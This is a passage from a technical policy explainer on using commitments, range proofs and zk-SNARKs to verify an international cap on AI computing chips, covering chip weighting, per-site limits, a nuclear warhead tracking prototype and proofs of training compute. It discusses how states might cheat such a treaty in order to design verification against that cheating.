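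The verifier has three sets of equations to check: the products are zero, the second list is the first minus one, and the digits rebuild the committed number. To check them all at once, the verifier multiplies each equation by a random weight and adds them up. If any equation is false, the combined equation is false too, except with negligible probability. The combined equation can be rearranged so that one side is the inner product of two lists (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) and the other side is a particular value.

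Country A masks both lists with random numbers so that they reveal nothing about the digits. Sending the masked lists would take 64 entries for a 32-digit number. The inner-product argument avoids sending them in full by repeatedly folding each list in half.

For example, the lists (1, 2) and (4, 3) have the inner product 4 + 6 = 10. Country A first commits to the two cross products, 1 · 3 = 3 and 2 · 4 = 8. The verifier then picks a random number x, say 2. Country A folds the first list into x · 1 + 2/x = 3 and the second into 4/x + x · 3 = 8. The product of the folded lists is 24, which must equal the old inner product plus x² times the first cross product plus the second cross product divided by x², or 10 + 12 + 2 = 24. To pass with a false inner product of 11, Country A would have to choose cross products that made up the difference before it knew x. Each fold adds only two elements to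 the proof and halves the lists, so lists of 32 entries shrink to one entry each after five folds.

The complete proof for n digits has 2·log₂ n + 9 elements of about 32 bytes each. For 32 digits, that is 19 elements, or 608 bytes, and each doubling of the digits adds 64 bytes. Gopalakrishna's Bulletproofs software took 6.2 milliseconds to make such a proof and 1.0 millisecond to check it on a single virtual processor.

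Proofs for many facilities combine into one. The prover joins all the digits into a single long list, so the proof grows with the logarithm of the number of facilities. Country A has four facility figures and the headroom, which is five numbers of 32 digits, and it would pad the list to 256 digits. Bünz and colleagues timed lists of several lengths on a laptop processor running at 2 gigahertz:

| What the proof covers, at 32 digits per number | Digits | Size | Time to make | Time to check |
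|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 32 | 610 bytes | 15 ms | 2.4 ms |
| Country A's four facilities and headroom | 256 | 803 bytes | 0.11 s | 10 ms |
| 511 facilities and headroom | 16,384 | 1,189 bytes | 6.2 s | 0.39 s |

For a country with 511 facilities, the commitments would take up about 16 kilobytes, over ten times as much as the proof that no committed amount is negative and that the total is under the cap.

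Several parties can also build one combined proof without showing each other their numbers, if they all follow the protocol. Firms X, Y and Z could use this to show that none of their three figures is negative. They could not use it to show the same for their joint headroom, because none of them knows that number or its digits.

Each proof must also be about the same encrypted or committed figure that the verifier adds up. *zk-DEAP* (Ramanan, Haldeman and Apthorpe, 2026) describes how this can fail in systems that encrypt each figure and attach a separate proof. If the limit is 255, a cheat can attach a valid proof about the number 34 to an encryption of 100,000, and the verifier adds 100,000 to the total. The paper's protocol prevents this with an extra step that ties the proof to the encryption. A Bulletproof about a Pedersen commitment doesn't need the extra step, because it refers directly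 to the commitment that goes into the product.

### Newer and quantum-resistant range proofs

Since 2018, researchers have made range proofs smaller and faster, usually with some tradeoff. Christ and colleagues collected proof sizes and timings for a 32-digit number. The timings come from different machines, so small differences between them mean little.

| Scheme | Size | Time to make | Time to check | Drawback |
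|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletproofs | 610 bytes | 6.3 ms | 1.4 ms | Checking time grows with the number of digits |
| BFGW with KZG commitments | 576 bytes | 9.6 ms | 5.7 ms | Needs a trusted setup |
| Sharp | 335 bytes | 1.0 ms | 0.7 ms | Weaker guarantee |
| Lattice proof by Attema and colleagues | 5,900 bytes | not given | not given | Size, and proofs for several numbers don't combine |

The size of a BFGW proof stays the same however many digits it covers. Sharp instead uses the fact, which doesn't involve digits, that every whole number from zero up is a sum of four squares and no negative number is. On a clock this can fail, since 1² + 3² = 10, which is the same as −1 on the 11-hour clock, so Sharp must also keep the numbers from wrapping around. In its fastest versions, a cheating prover can still pass the check using fractions in place of whole numbers. Christ and colleagues consider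 this acceptable for anonymous credentials but not for every proof in a private payment system. A compute cap resembles the payment system, because the verifier then adds the hidden numbers together.

For Country A, saving a few milliseconds or a few hundred bytes doesn't justify a weaker guarantee. Christ and colleagues note that Bulletproofs are the most widely used range proofs and that a reliable software library can matter more than a modest gain in speed. Bulletproofs+ and the scheme in *VeRange* (Zhou and Chau, 2025) also need no trusted setup. Bulletproofs+ cuts a 64-digit proof to 576 bytes, and the *VeRange* scheme takes less computation to check.

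A quantum computer would be a better reason to switch. The soundness of Bulletproofs depends on the discrete logarithm problem being hard, so a country that could solve it could prove that a headroom of −10,000 was positive. Lattice range proofs should withstand a quantum computer, and they have shrunk from 58,000 bytes for a 32-digit number in a 2019 scheme to the 5,900 bytes in the table. At that size, Country A's five proofs would total about 30 kilobytes. For much larger statements, Seiler and Steuer (2026) put the best lattice proofs at under 100 kilobytes regardless of size, although making them zero-knowledge takes additional work. Proofs based only on hash functions are another option. In the system by Ramanan and colleagues, a participant's whole submission, including the encrypted figure, takes 18,803 bytes with a hash-based proof and 924 with a Bulletproof.

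The size of lattice range proofs would not be a problem for a country. But a range proof has to be compatible with the commitments it is used with, so a country that wants lattice range proofs would normally replace its Pedersen commitments too. It would then depend on newer software that fewer people have tested.

### Exchanges that prove they can repay their customers

Cryptocurrency exchanges already use this kind of arithmetic. An exchange holds its customers' coins, and the customers want to know that the coins are still there. When the exchange Mt. Gox went bankrupt in 2014, 744,000 bitcoins were missing. Nobody had noticed for years, according to a press report that Deng and Clark quote.

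In 2013 the Bitcoin developer Greg Maxwell proposed a cryptographic proof that an exchange could cover its customers' balances, but the exchange had to reveal its total assets and which addresses it controlled. In Princeton CITP's *Provisions*, a post on the blog of Princeton University's technology policy center, one of the designers of a later scheme explains that exchanges cited these privacy risks as a reason not to publish such proofs, and relied on auditors they trusted. That later scheme, by Dagher, Bünz and colleagues (2015), in *Provisions*, keeps the addresses, the holdings, the debts and the customer information secret. It corresponds closely to a compute cap:

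| Compute cap | Proof of solvency |
|---|---|
| The cap (public) | The exchange's total assets (hidden) |
| One facility's figure | One customer's balance |
| Headroom | Assets minus total balances |
| A fictitious facility with −50,000 | An invented customer with a negative balance |

An exchange that is short of coins could understate its debts by including negative entries, just as a country over the cap could understate its compute. Provisions therefore needs a range proof for every customer. For an exchange with two million customers, these range proofs took up more than 13 of the full proof's 18 gigabytes. Bünz and colleagues calculate that Bulletproofs would shrink them to under 2 kilobytes combined, leaving a full proof of about 62 megabytes that consists mostly of one commitment per customer.

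Binance, one of the largest exchanges, has deployed a proof of this kind using general-purpose proof software. Deng and Clark cite Binance's own test, which took a day and a half on 100 servers for 100 million accounts, and estimate that their method would take under ten minutes on the same number of servers. A national declaration is much smaller, with only a few hundred entries.

The exchanges' experience also shows how a prover can cheat even when the arithmetic is right. An exchange can leave a customer out, so each customer has to look up their own balance in the proof. Data centers can't do this for themselves, so inspectors have to check that none are missing. An exchange can also show two customers with equal balances the same entry and count it only once. Deng and Clark prevent this by attaching a unique label to each balance, and the facility labels on Country A's commitments likewise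 prevent two sites of equal size from being counted as one.

A prover can also cheat by moving assets temporarily. Solvency proofs usually cover a single moment, so an exchange can borrow coins from an accomplice for that moment. Dagher and colleagues offer an extension that stops exchanges from colluding this way. A country over its cap would do the reverse, for example by moving 10,000 H100-equivalents onto a friendly country's books just before the count and taking them back afterwards. If all the countries have to commit at the same moment, the friendly country can hide those chips only if it has room for them under its own cap.

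## Adding up different kinds of chips and limiting each facility

So far, Country A's first facility has had a single figure, 120,000 H100-equivalents. But data center operators count physical chips of several makes and ages, some of them many times faster than others, so counting each chip as one would give a misleading total. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes for Google, rose by about 65% in one quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips. Their combined computing power doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips were more powerful, so a cap on the number of chips would have understated the growth.

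### Setting the weights

The simplest weights for a treaty's list of chips come from peak speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so it counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses 16-bit operations instead. US export controls use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840.

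These measures usually agree, because a chip can usually process twice as many numbers when they are half as long. They disagree when one chip has a mode that another lacks, and none of them accounts for memory. A chip that runs a finished AI model has to read the model's billions of parameters from memory repeatedly, and often spends more time waiting for data than calculating.

SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a catalog kept by a chip research firm, gives the memory size and memory bandwidth (the speed of reading from memory) of three Nvidia chips. With the H100 counted as 1, the other two would get these weights:

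| Measure | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 1.00 | 2.27 |
| Operations on 4-bit numbers | 1.00 | 4.55 |
| Memory size | 1.76 | 2.25 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.43 | 2.39 |

The B200's weight doubles in the second row because the H100 has no 4-bit mode and handles 4-bit numbers at its 8-bit speed. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, notes in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* that the two have the same processing performance. A cap based on TPP would count them as equal, although the H200 is better at running models.

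The ranking of two chips can also reverse depending on the metric. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, to fit under US export limits. Its TPP is only about 15% of the H100's, but its memory is about 20% faster.

Tests on real work don't settle how the chips rank either. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026), in *The Iron(wood) Throne*, compared how much text a dollar buys on Google's TPUv7 and its competitors. With one model running on 8-bit numbers, the TPUv7 produced 1.2 to 2.7 times as much per dollar as Nvidia's B200 and B300. Nvidia's chips produced more per dollar when they ran the same model on 4-bit numbers, with some loss of quality. With a different model, the TPUv7 did about as well as Nvidia's newer GB300, even when the GB300 used 4-bit numbers. These results depend on prices, so they can't be used directly as weights, but they show how much the ranking depends on the model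 and the number format.

A rough measure is less of a problem for export controls than for a cap, because export controls depend only on whether a chip is above or below a threshold. IFP notes that the H100 and H200 exceed the TPP threshold almost tenfold. Under a cap, any error in a chip's conversion ratio is multiplied by the number of chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* proposes that companies publish their conversion ratios with every disclosure, so that outsiders can at least spot a suspiciously low one. A treaty would do better to fix the ratios in advance, since each side would want low ratios for the chips it owns most of.

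### Buying chips that the formula undercounts

Once the weights are public, a declarer can look for chips that do more than their weight suggests. Suppose the treaty uses TPP, so an H20 counts as 0.15. Country A could fill its headroom of 40,000 with about 267,000 H20s, which together would read data from memory as fast as about 318,000 H100s. They would be poorly suited to training a new model, which depends more on arithmetic, but they could run a great many copies of an existing one.

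Judging by prices, buyers seem to value chip features that TPP doesn't measure. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 a dollar spent on H20s bought about a third as much TPP as a dollar spent on H100s, yet buyers spent $4.4 billion on H20s in the first quarter. Chinese buyers had few legal alternatives, so the price is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the memory figures.

The gap can also open without anyone trying to exploit it. The measure in *Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026) accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as peak speed. Li applied it to chip sales in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* and found that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold, while capacity in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6-fold. Each H100-equivalent could therefore do about 77% more of this work at the end of the year than at the start. A cap in H100-equivalents meant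 to limit how many AI agents a country can run would have become much looser without anyone changing it.

Weighting chips by memory bandwidth would create a different loophole. Most AI chips use separate high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the usual bandwidth figures measure the speed of the connection to it. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that Groq and Cerebras build the memory into the chip. A formula based only on HBM would give such a chip a weight of zero.

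A treaty could set two caps, one on arithmetic and one on memory bandwidth, and require every country to stay under both. Or it could assign each chip the highest of its weights under several measures, which would give the H20 a weight of about 1.2 instead of 0.15. Either rule would remove most of the gain from buying H20s, but the second would overcount chips that score high on only one measure.

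### Weighted sums of hidden counts

Public weights add almost nothing to the cryptographic work. Suppose the first facility holds three types of chip, with notional weights of 1, 2.5 and 0.4. Written in tenths, the weights are whole numbers:

| Chip type | Secret count | Public weight in tenths | Count × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 10 | 200,000 |
| 2 | 32,000 | 25 | 800,000 |
| 3 | 50,000 | 4 | 200,000 |
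| All | 102,000 | | 1,200,000 |

The 1,200,000 tenths are the 120,000 H100-equivalents of Country A's declaration. But now Country A commits to the three counts, as K₁, K₂ and K₃, and the verifier applies the weights. It does this by raising each commitment to the power of its weight w, just as it handled the place values in the range proof by hand:

(g^n · h^s)^w = g^(w·n) · h^(w·s)

In the toy system modulo 23, the commitment to 4 with randomness 3 was 18. Its square is 324, which leaves 2, and the commitment to 8 with randomness 6 also leaves 2. For the facility, the verifier computes

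C₁ = K₁^10 · K₂^25 · K₃^4 = g^1,200,000 · h^(10s₁ + 25s₂ + 4s₃)

This takes 14 multiplications. Raising K₂ to the power 25, for instance, takes four squarings to reach K₂^16 and two more multiplications to combine K₂^16, K₂^8 and K₂. Country A doesn't have to prove that it used the right weights, because the verifier applied them. The rest works as before, with a cap of 3,000,000 tenths. To check a second cap, the verifier would apply a second set of weights to the same commitments, and Country A would add one more number to its range proof.

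The range proof must cover every count, because a check on site totals alone would miss a negative entry for one chip type. For example, a false entry of −50,000 type 3 chips would lower the site's total by 20,000 H100-equivalents and still leave it positive.

### Whole numbers and rounding

The weights have to be whole numbers because exponents wrap around like hours on a clock, which changes what fractions mean. On the 11-hour clock, half of 5 is 8, because 8 + 8 = 16, which is the same as 5. Expressing the weights in tenths and multiplying the cap by 10 avoids this.

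Rounding chip weights to tenths can push a country that is near the cap over it. The B200's TPP is 2.2727 times the H100's, which rounds to 2.3, so a country with 100,000 B200s would declare about 2,700 H100-equivalents too many. If it was only 2,000 below the cap, the rounding error would put it over. Rounded to thousandths, the weight is 2.273 and the error falls to about 27. Finer units require only a few extra multiplications, so a treaty has no reason to use coarse ones.

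Rounding down is riskier. A weak chip worth 0.04 of an H100 would count as zero if rounded down to the nearest tenth, so a country could buy a million of them, worth 40,000 H100-equivalents, without raising its total. Rounding every weight up closes this loophole. If weights are in thousandths, the amount this adds to honest owners' totals is tiny compared with the disagreement over whether an H20 should count as 0.15 or 1.2.

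### Hiding which types of chip a site holds

If Country A publishes three commitments for its first site and labels them by chip type, rivals learn which chips are there. That could reveal a smuggling route or the arrival of a new domestic chip. To avoid this, Country A can publish a commitment for every type on the treaty's list and commit to zero for the types the site doesn't have, as it would for decoy sites.

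The list would be long, since Epoch AI's database of AI hardware covers more than 180 chips. With 180 types and four sites, Country A would publish 720 commitments, about 23 kilobytes in total. The combined range proof would still be only about 1.2 kilobytes, and making it would take roughly 12 seconds on the laptop processor that Bünz and colleagues used.

Country A could instead calculate each site's weighted total itself and commit only to that, which hides the chip types with a single commitment. The verifier could no longer check the weights, but a declarer willing to use false weights could just as easily submit false counts, and inspectors who visit a site would catch either one. Committing to each type's count separately also lets inspectors check one type of chip without learning how many of the others a site holds, and lets the treaty's weights change without new commitments.

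Sometimes the weight itself is secret, as it might be for a military chip whose performance a state won't disclose. The verifier would then have to multiply two hidden numbers, but combining Pedersen commitments only adds them. *Emission Impossible* (Man, Jaffer and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem for carbon emissions. A data center's emissions for one customer are its energy use times the customer's share times the carbon intensity of the electricity. Its operator wants to hide the energy use and the share, and sometimes the carbon intensity too. The paper proposes a zk-SNARK, a general-purpose proof, which also shows that the electricity supplier signed the carbon intensity. For a secret chip, a testing laboratory that both sides accept could sign the weight.

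### A limit on every facility

A treaty may also want to limit each site. Scher and Thiergart expect that, without restrictions, the largest training runs would take place in a few large data centers, so a limit per site would make such runs harder to organize. Suppose it is 150,000 H100-equivalents. For the first facility the verifier computes

g^1,500,000 / C₁

which is a commitment to 300,000 tenths, the 30,000 H100-equivalents of room left at that site. The other three sites have 70,000, 105,000 and 135,000 to spare. Country A adds the four numbers to its combined range proof, and the verifier learns only that every site is within the limit.

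The proof grows only slightly. If each site declares three chip types, Country A has twelve counts and the national headroom to prove, which takes 864 bytes by the Bulletproofs formula. Adding the four site limits increases the proof to 928 bytes.

This works because the limit is public and the same for every site. If military sites had a lower limit than commercial ones, the limit that the verifier applied to each commitment would reveal which sites were military.

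### Padding the list of sites

The decoys that can hide Country A's number of facilities would also pass a site limit, because they contain zero chips. All countries should pad their lists to the same length, since a length Country A chose itself would still hint at how many facilities it has. With 64 entries and 180 chip types, a declaration would have 11,520 commitments, about 370 kilobytes in total, and a laptop would need a little over three minutes to make the range proof.

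Inspections weaken this protection. If four of the 64 entries are real, inspectors who draw at random need 13 draws on average to find one. A rival who learns how many draws they needed can estimate the number of real sites, and would do so fairly accurately after several rounds. Drawing sites with probability proportional to declared size would skip the decoys, but the more Country A had understated a site's size, the less likely inspectors would be to draw it.

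Satellites already show most of the big sites in open countries, so padding the list with decoys would mainly protect small or military ones. It would also help a cheater, who could list a real site as a decoy. The parties to a treaty could reasonably decide that the number of sites is not worth hiding.

### When the weights change

The list needs updating whenever a new chip appears. Nobody can declare a chip that has no row, so the list should include a spare row for unlisted chips. That row's weight should be high enough that owners will want to have new chips tested.

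Changing the weight of an existing chip is harder on the declarer. If the treaty raised type 2 from 25 tenths to 40, the 32,000 chips of that type would add 48,000 H100-equivalents to Country A's total. That would take it from 260,000 to 308,000, over the cap, even if Country A bought no new chips. The first facility would rise to 168,000 and exceed the site limit too. Countries would need notice of such a change and time to sell or switch off chips.

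The old commitments remain usable because they contain chip counts, to which the verifier can apply the new weights. But Country A must not open its total under both sets of weights. A rival who saw totals of 260,000 and 308,000 could divide the difference by 1.5, the amount the treaty added to the weight of type 2 chips, and learn that Country A has 32,000 of them. Range proofs on the headroom avoid this because they never reveal the totals.

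### Splitting a site

A country with 170,000 H100-equivalents on one campus can get around a site limit of 150,000 by declaring two facilities of 85,000 each. Both range proofs pass. Splitting the campus doesn't help evade the national cap, because the national total stays the same, but it defeats the site limit unless the treaty defines a facility in a way inspectors can check.

Distance is becoming a less useful test of which chips belong to the same facility as training across many sites improves. Scher and Thiergart mention sites of about 5,000 chips jointly carrying out a large training run. At that size, 34 sites could replace the campus. A treaty could instead count any chips joined by fast links as a single facility. Scher and Thiergart think limits on the data flowing in and out of a group of chips are promising. Inspectors would need physical access to enforce these limits, but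 they wouldn't need to see any code. Each group could still exchange enough data to serve customers, but too little for separate groups to train a model together efficiently.

Two firms that each rent half of a building can split a site without meaning to. To prove that the whole building is within the limit, they would need either a landlord they both trust or multiparty computation, like firms X, Y and Z with their joint cap.

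An exemption for small sites would be a bigger loophole, because it would affect the national cap as well. If sites under 1,000 H100-equivalents didn't have to declare, a country could legally keep 50,000 out of its total by spreading them across 100 sites of 500 each. Scher and Thiergart consider exempting data centers with few AI chips but conclude that a treaty may have to monitor even relatively small ones, since a state that wanted to cheat would probably use many scattered sites.

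## General-purpose proofs for rules that a sum cannot express

Weighted sums and range proofs can enforce a national cap and a limit on every site, because both rules compare a total with a public number. An exemption for small sites is harder. Suppose a treaty counts only sites with at least 1,000 H100-equivalents, and Country A wants to hide which of its sites are exempt. Each site's size must then be multiplied by 1 if the site counts and by 0 if it is exempt. The size and the multiplier are both secret, and combining their Pedersen commitments can't multiply them.

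Sums can check only some rules about movement. They can show that this round's chip count equals last round's plus purchases minus scrapped chips, as long as Country A commits to those figures too. They can't show that a particular server moved from the first site to the second within three days, or that an inspector signed for every server the country scrapped. Chip counts also can't show whether a single training run stayed under a cap, because they don't record what the chips computed.

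Cryptographers could design a special proof for each such rule, but a treaty might have dozens of rules, and the parties might change them often. A zk-SNARK (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is a short proof that works for any rule the parties can write as a program.

### From a rule to a short proof

A compiler turns the program into a list of equations called constraints, each of which multiplies two quantities. For the exemption, let x be the site's size, y the amount that counts toward the cap, and b a switch that is 1 if the site counts and 0 if it is exempt. A fourth number, d, measures how far the site is from the threshold. The constraints are:

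- b · (b − 1) = 0, so the switch is either 0 or 1.
- b · x = y, so an exempt site adds nothing to the total.
- b · (2x − 1,999) = d + x − 999, which makes d equal to x − 1,000 if the site counts and 999 − x if it is exempt.
- For each of the 32 binary digits of d, the digit times itself minus one is zero, so d can't be negative.

This makes 35 constraints. The secret values that satisfy them, including the digits, are called the witness. The last row of this table shows a large site trying to pass as exempt:

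| Site | x | b | d | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, exempt | 500 | 0 | 499 | 0 |
| Large, counted | 15,000 | 1 | 14,000 | 15,000 |
| Large, posing as exempt | 15,000 | 0 | −14,001 | 0 |

The false entry fails because −14,001 doesn't fit in 32 digits once it wraps around.

As with a range proof, x must be the number the site committed to. If the commitment is a hash, the program recomputes the hash from x and the random string and compares it with the published value.

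Country A could prove each constraint separately, as it did for the binary digits in the range proof by hand, but the proof would then grow with the program. A zk-SNARK checks all the constraints at once, using polynomials. Suppose there are only two, 3 · 4 = 12 and 2 · 5 = 10, which might be two hidden chip counts multiplied by two secret weights. Country A finds the line that equals 3 at position 1 and 2 at position 2, which is 4 − t. It does the same for the second factors, 4 and 5, which gives 3 + t, and for the products, which gives 14 − 2t. It then multiplies the first two lines and subtracts the third:

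(4 − t)(3 + t) − (14 − 2t) = −(t − 1)(t − 2)

The result is zero at positions 1 and 2 because both equations hold, so it is a multiple of (t − 1)(t − 2). If Country A claimed that 2 · 5 = 11, the third line would be 13 − t and the result would be −(t − 1)², which is not a multiple of (t − 1)(t − 2).

It is enough to test this at one position that Country A could not predict. At t = 7, (t − 1)(t − 2) is 30. The honest lines give −30, which is −1 times 30 as required, while the false ones give −36. Two different polynomials can agree at only a limited number of positions, so even with millions of constraints, a false claim has almost no chance of passing when the position is drawn from about 10^77 possibilities.

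In Groth16, a widely used zk-SNARK, the position comes from a trusted setup, which publishes it only in the exponents of public numbers. Country A can evaluate its polynomials there without learning the position, and it adds random masks so that the results reveal nothing about the witness. The verifier then checks the equation with a *pairing*, an operation on certain elliptic curves that multiplies two hidden numbers once. The proof consists of three curve points however long the program is, but the time to make it grows with the number of constraints.

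### A prototype that tracks nuclear warheads

The closest thing to a working arms-control system of this kind tracks warheads instead of chips. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes software that lets the United States and Russia check each other's handling of individual warheads without seeing the records. Past treaties mostly counted missiles and bombers because warheads are small, easy to move and secret, which is also true of AI chips. The developers showed a proof of concept to the US State Department in 2023. Retired officials who had worked on both countries' warhead databases helped them write realistic rules, though the rules are hypothetical.

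Each warhead has a "passport", a list with one entry for every event in its life. An entry has 11 fields, including the time, the location, the warhead's status, the operation, the people responsible and a hash of the previous entry. After each event, the warhead's owner adds an entry and hashes each field together with its own random string. The owner then hashes the results in pairs, and those hashes in pairs, until one hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the final hash, the root, is the commitment to the whole entry. The owner sends the root to the other country with a zk-SNARK.

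The proof takes the new entry and the previous one as its witness and shows that the treaty allows the step between them. Under the American rules, for example, the new time must be later than the old one, a transfer of custody must name two different people, and a trip between two places must take an allowed length of time. If a country altered an old entry, that entry's hash would no longer match the one in the next entry, so the record would not fit the roots that the other country already holds. The hash of the previous entry stays hidden like every other field, so the other country can't tell which roots belong to the same warhead or how many warheads there are.

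At agreed intervals, each country may pick some of the stored roots and ask the other to reveal certain fields. The owner reveals those fields and the neighboring hashes that lead up to the root, which takes 346 bytes on average. The rest of the entry stays hidden. In one example, Russia asks about an entry and learns that it records maintenance in Texas. If Russia also sees the link to the previous entry, it can work out some of that entry too. Revealing a field commits the owner to a statement that the other side can compare with its satellite images and intelligence.

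The system also allows for accidents. Suppose a blizzard delays a Russian train by 24 hours, so a trip that is allowed 72 to 80 hours takes too long. Russia can't produce the usual proof, so it flags the entry as an exception, proves that it did so, and opens the field that explains the delay. The United States can accept the explanation or take the matter to a joint commission. A compute treaty would need a similar procedure for fires, failed deliveries and broken servers.

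Perry and Zhukov tested the software on a rented cloud machine with 64 gigabytes of memory:

| Measure | Russian rules | American rules |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints | 23,254,511 | 23,266,813 |
| Time to compute the witness | 4 min 24 s | 4 min 25 s |
| Time to make the proof | 32 min 49 s | 32 min 50 s |
| Time to check the proof | 23.18 ms | 22.69 ms |
| Proof size | 384 bytes | 384 bytes |

They calculate that 10,000 updates a day for 30 years would leave the other side only 22.3 gigabytes to store. Making the proofs, at about 37 minutes per update, would keep some 260 such machines busy around the clock, which is still a small expense for a nuclear power. Country A would need far fewer machines. If it tracked servers of eight chips, its 260,000 H100s would need 32,500 passports, and one event per server per year would mean about 89 updates a day, which three machines could handle.

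The design checks each entry against the one before it but never computes a total, so the proofs alone can't limit the number of warheads. Enforcing a cap in a compute treaty would require each update to include a hidden national total as well. The program would check that the new total equals the old one plus or minus the number of chips in the event, and that it does not exceed 300,000.

### Two hash functions and what they cost

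The United States and Russia each worry that the other's cryptographic standards might contain a deliberate weakness. Perry and Zhukov therefore hash everything with both the American SHA-256 and the Russian GOST R 34.11-94 and concatenate the results. To swap one record for another, a cheat would need a false record that matches the original under both functions, so a secret flaw in only one of them would not be enough.

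This pairing protects binding better than secrecy. If either function leaked something about its input, the leak would appear in the published commitment however good the other function was. The risk is small, because the known weaknesses of hash functions mostly concern finding two inputs with the same hash, but a country that distrusts its rival's function has some reason to worry about its own secrets. The pairing also doesn't cover the rest of the system, where both sides have to rely on the same proof method, Groth16, and on its trusted setup. A treaty between the United States and China could pair SHA-256 with SM3, the Chinese standard, in the same way.

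The pairing is also the main reason proofs take half an hour. The treaty rules are mostly comparisons and list lookups, which take few constraints (35 for the exemption rule). But the program must also recompute the hashes of the new entry and the previous one. SHA-256 shuffles and combines individual bits over 64 rounds, which is fast on an ordinary processor. In a zk-SNARK, each constraint is a multiplication modulo a huge prime, so the program has to handle nearly every bit separately. Combining two 32-bit strings takes about 32 constraints.

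Cryptographers have designed other hash functions specifically for these proofs. Poseidon uses only additions and multiplications modulo the same prime as the proof, so it needs far fewer constraints. According to Perry and Zhukov, proving that an item belongs to a large Merkle tree takes about 826,000 constraints with SHA-256 and 4,050 with Poseidon. Switching would greatly reduce the proving time with few other changes. But Poseidon is much newer than SHA-256, and a government that doesn't trust its rival's standard may not trust a function that neither side has standardized. With a few hundred updates a day, Country A could easily keep using the slower functions.

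### Proving what a training run did

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, over many steps, each of which processes a batch of data. A run's total FLOP is roughly the FLOP in one step times the number of steps. A declarer that wants to prove it kept to a limit, such as the 10^24 FLOP in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, therefore has to prove which steps it carried out.

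Turning every step of a computation into constraints would be too slow to be practical. *Verde* (2025), a paper on checking machine-learning work, reports that such proofs take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work they check, and that proving a single training step of a small network takes about 15 minutes. For running a trained language model, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reports a slowdown of thousands of times.

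AI chips and proof systems do arithmetic differently. Chips round after every operation, so the order of operations matters. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the chip adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Proof systems use exact whole numbers, so earlier ones proved a whole-number version of the model, which is slightly different from the computation the chips performed.

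Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose to avoid both problems by recording the whole run and proving only random samples of it, with constraints that reproduce the chips' rounding. Their scheme has four parts:

- Before training, the declarer publishes a hash that fixes the training procedure, the data, the starting weights and any promises, such as a maximum number of FLOP. The procedure itself stays secret.
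- The verifier picks random items from the data, and the declarer runs one step on them and proves that it followed the procedure.
- During training, the chips hash six intermediate results per layer of the model at every step. Devices on the cables between servers, called network taps, hash the traffic independently, because a declarer that made all the hashes itself could invent a consistent record of a run that never happened.
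- The verifier challenges random steps. The declarer reruns each one from stored weights and proves that randomly chosen numbers match the hashes and follow from the inputs.

With 4,605 random checks, the verifier would miss a deviation that affects 1% of the numbers only about once in 10^20 attempts, but it would miss one that affects 0.01% of them 63% of the time.

To enforce a FLOP limit, each proof carries a running count. The program adds the current step's FLOP to the count and confirms that the total is still below the promised limit. With a limit of 10^24, a run the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would fail this check after less than 3% of its steps. A declarer might try to split a long run in two, starting the second from the final weights of the first. Comparing hashes of the weights would not reveal the link if the declarer changed the weights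 slightly, so a treaty would have to require that starting weights come from a public random seed.

Peigné and colleagues estimate that all this would add about 2 to 10% to the cost of a $100 million run. Most of that comes from making the chips repeat a calculation bit for bit, which added 1.6 to 8.2% in tests on a small model. Hashing adds about 0.5 to 1.5%. These figures assume one way of dividing a model among chips. Under another common arrangement, the available settings for exact repetition reduce the bandwidth between chips by 64 to 89%, and a solution exists only as a design.

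They expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, or by mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. The estimate depends on progress on 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the part of training that works out how to adjust each weight. They write that nobody has done this for a model with even a million parameters. They apparently mean in the chips' own arithmetic, since they also list earlier systems that proved training steps with whole numbers. If this turns out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

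So far, the proposal also leaves out much of current practice, including mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of their weights for each word), reinforcement learning after the main training run, and training across several data centers. These gaps matter for a treaty because a declarer could move its effort into whatever the proofs don't cover.

### Rerunning samples in a sealed room

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, MIRI) proposes an alternative that starts in much the same way. Network taps hash the traffic in and out of groups of AI servers, and the verifier later picks random hashes to check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes taps that would do this for a whole data center. The declarer then brings the selected data itself into a sealed room inside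 its own facility, rather than proving anything about it. The room has no connection to the outside except a few controlled one-way links.

The room contains at least three computers from different supply chains, one trusted by the declarer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each reruns the recorded work and checks whether it gives the recorded result and complies with the rules. Only a short verdict leaves the room, and only if the computers agree. Splitters copy the light in the optical fiber, so both sides see exactly what leaves.

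Cankaya's draft calls this "tentative plan A" and zero-knowledge proofs "tentative plan B", partly because a treaty might need verification within weeks or months, which favors equipment that manufacturers already sell. The room can also run any program, including AI systems that judge what a workload was for, whereas a proof needs a precisely written rule. And the declarer and verifier don't need a chip that both trust. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build shared trusted electronics and managed only extremely simple devices.

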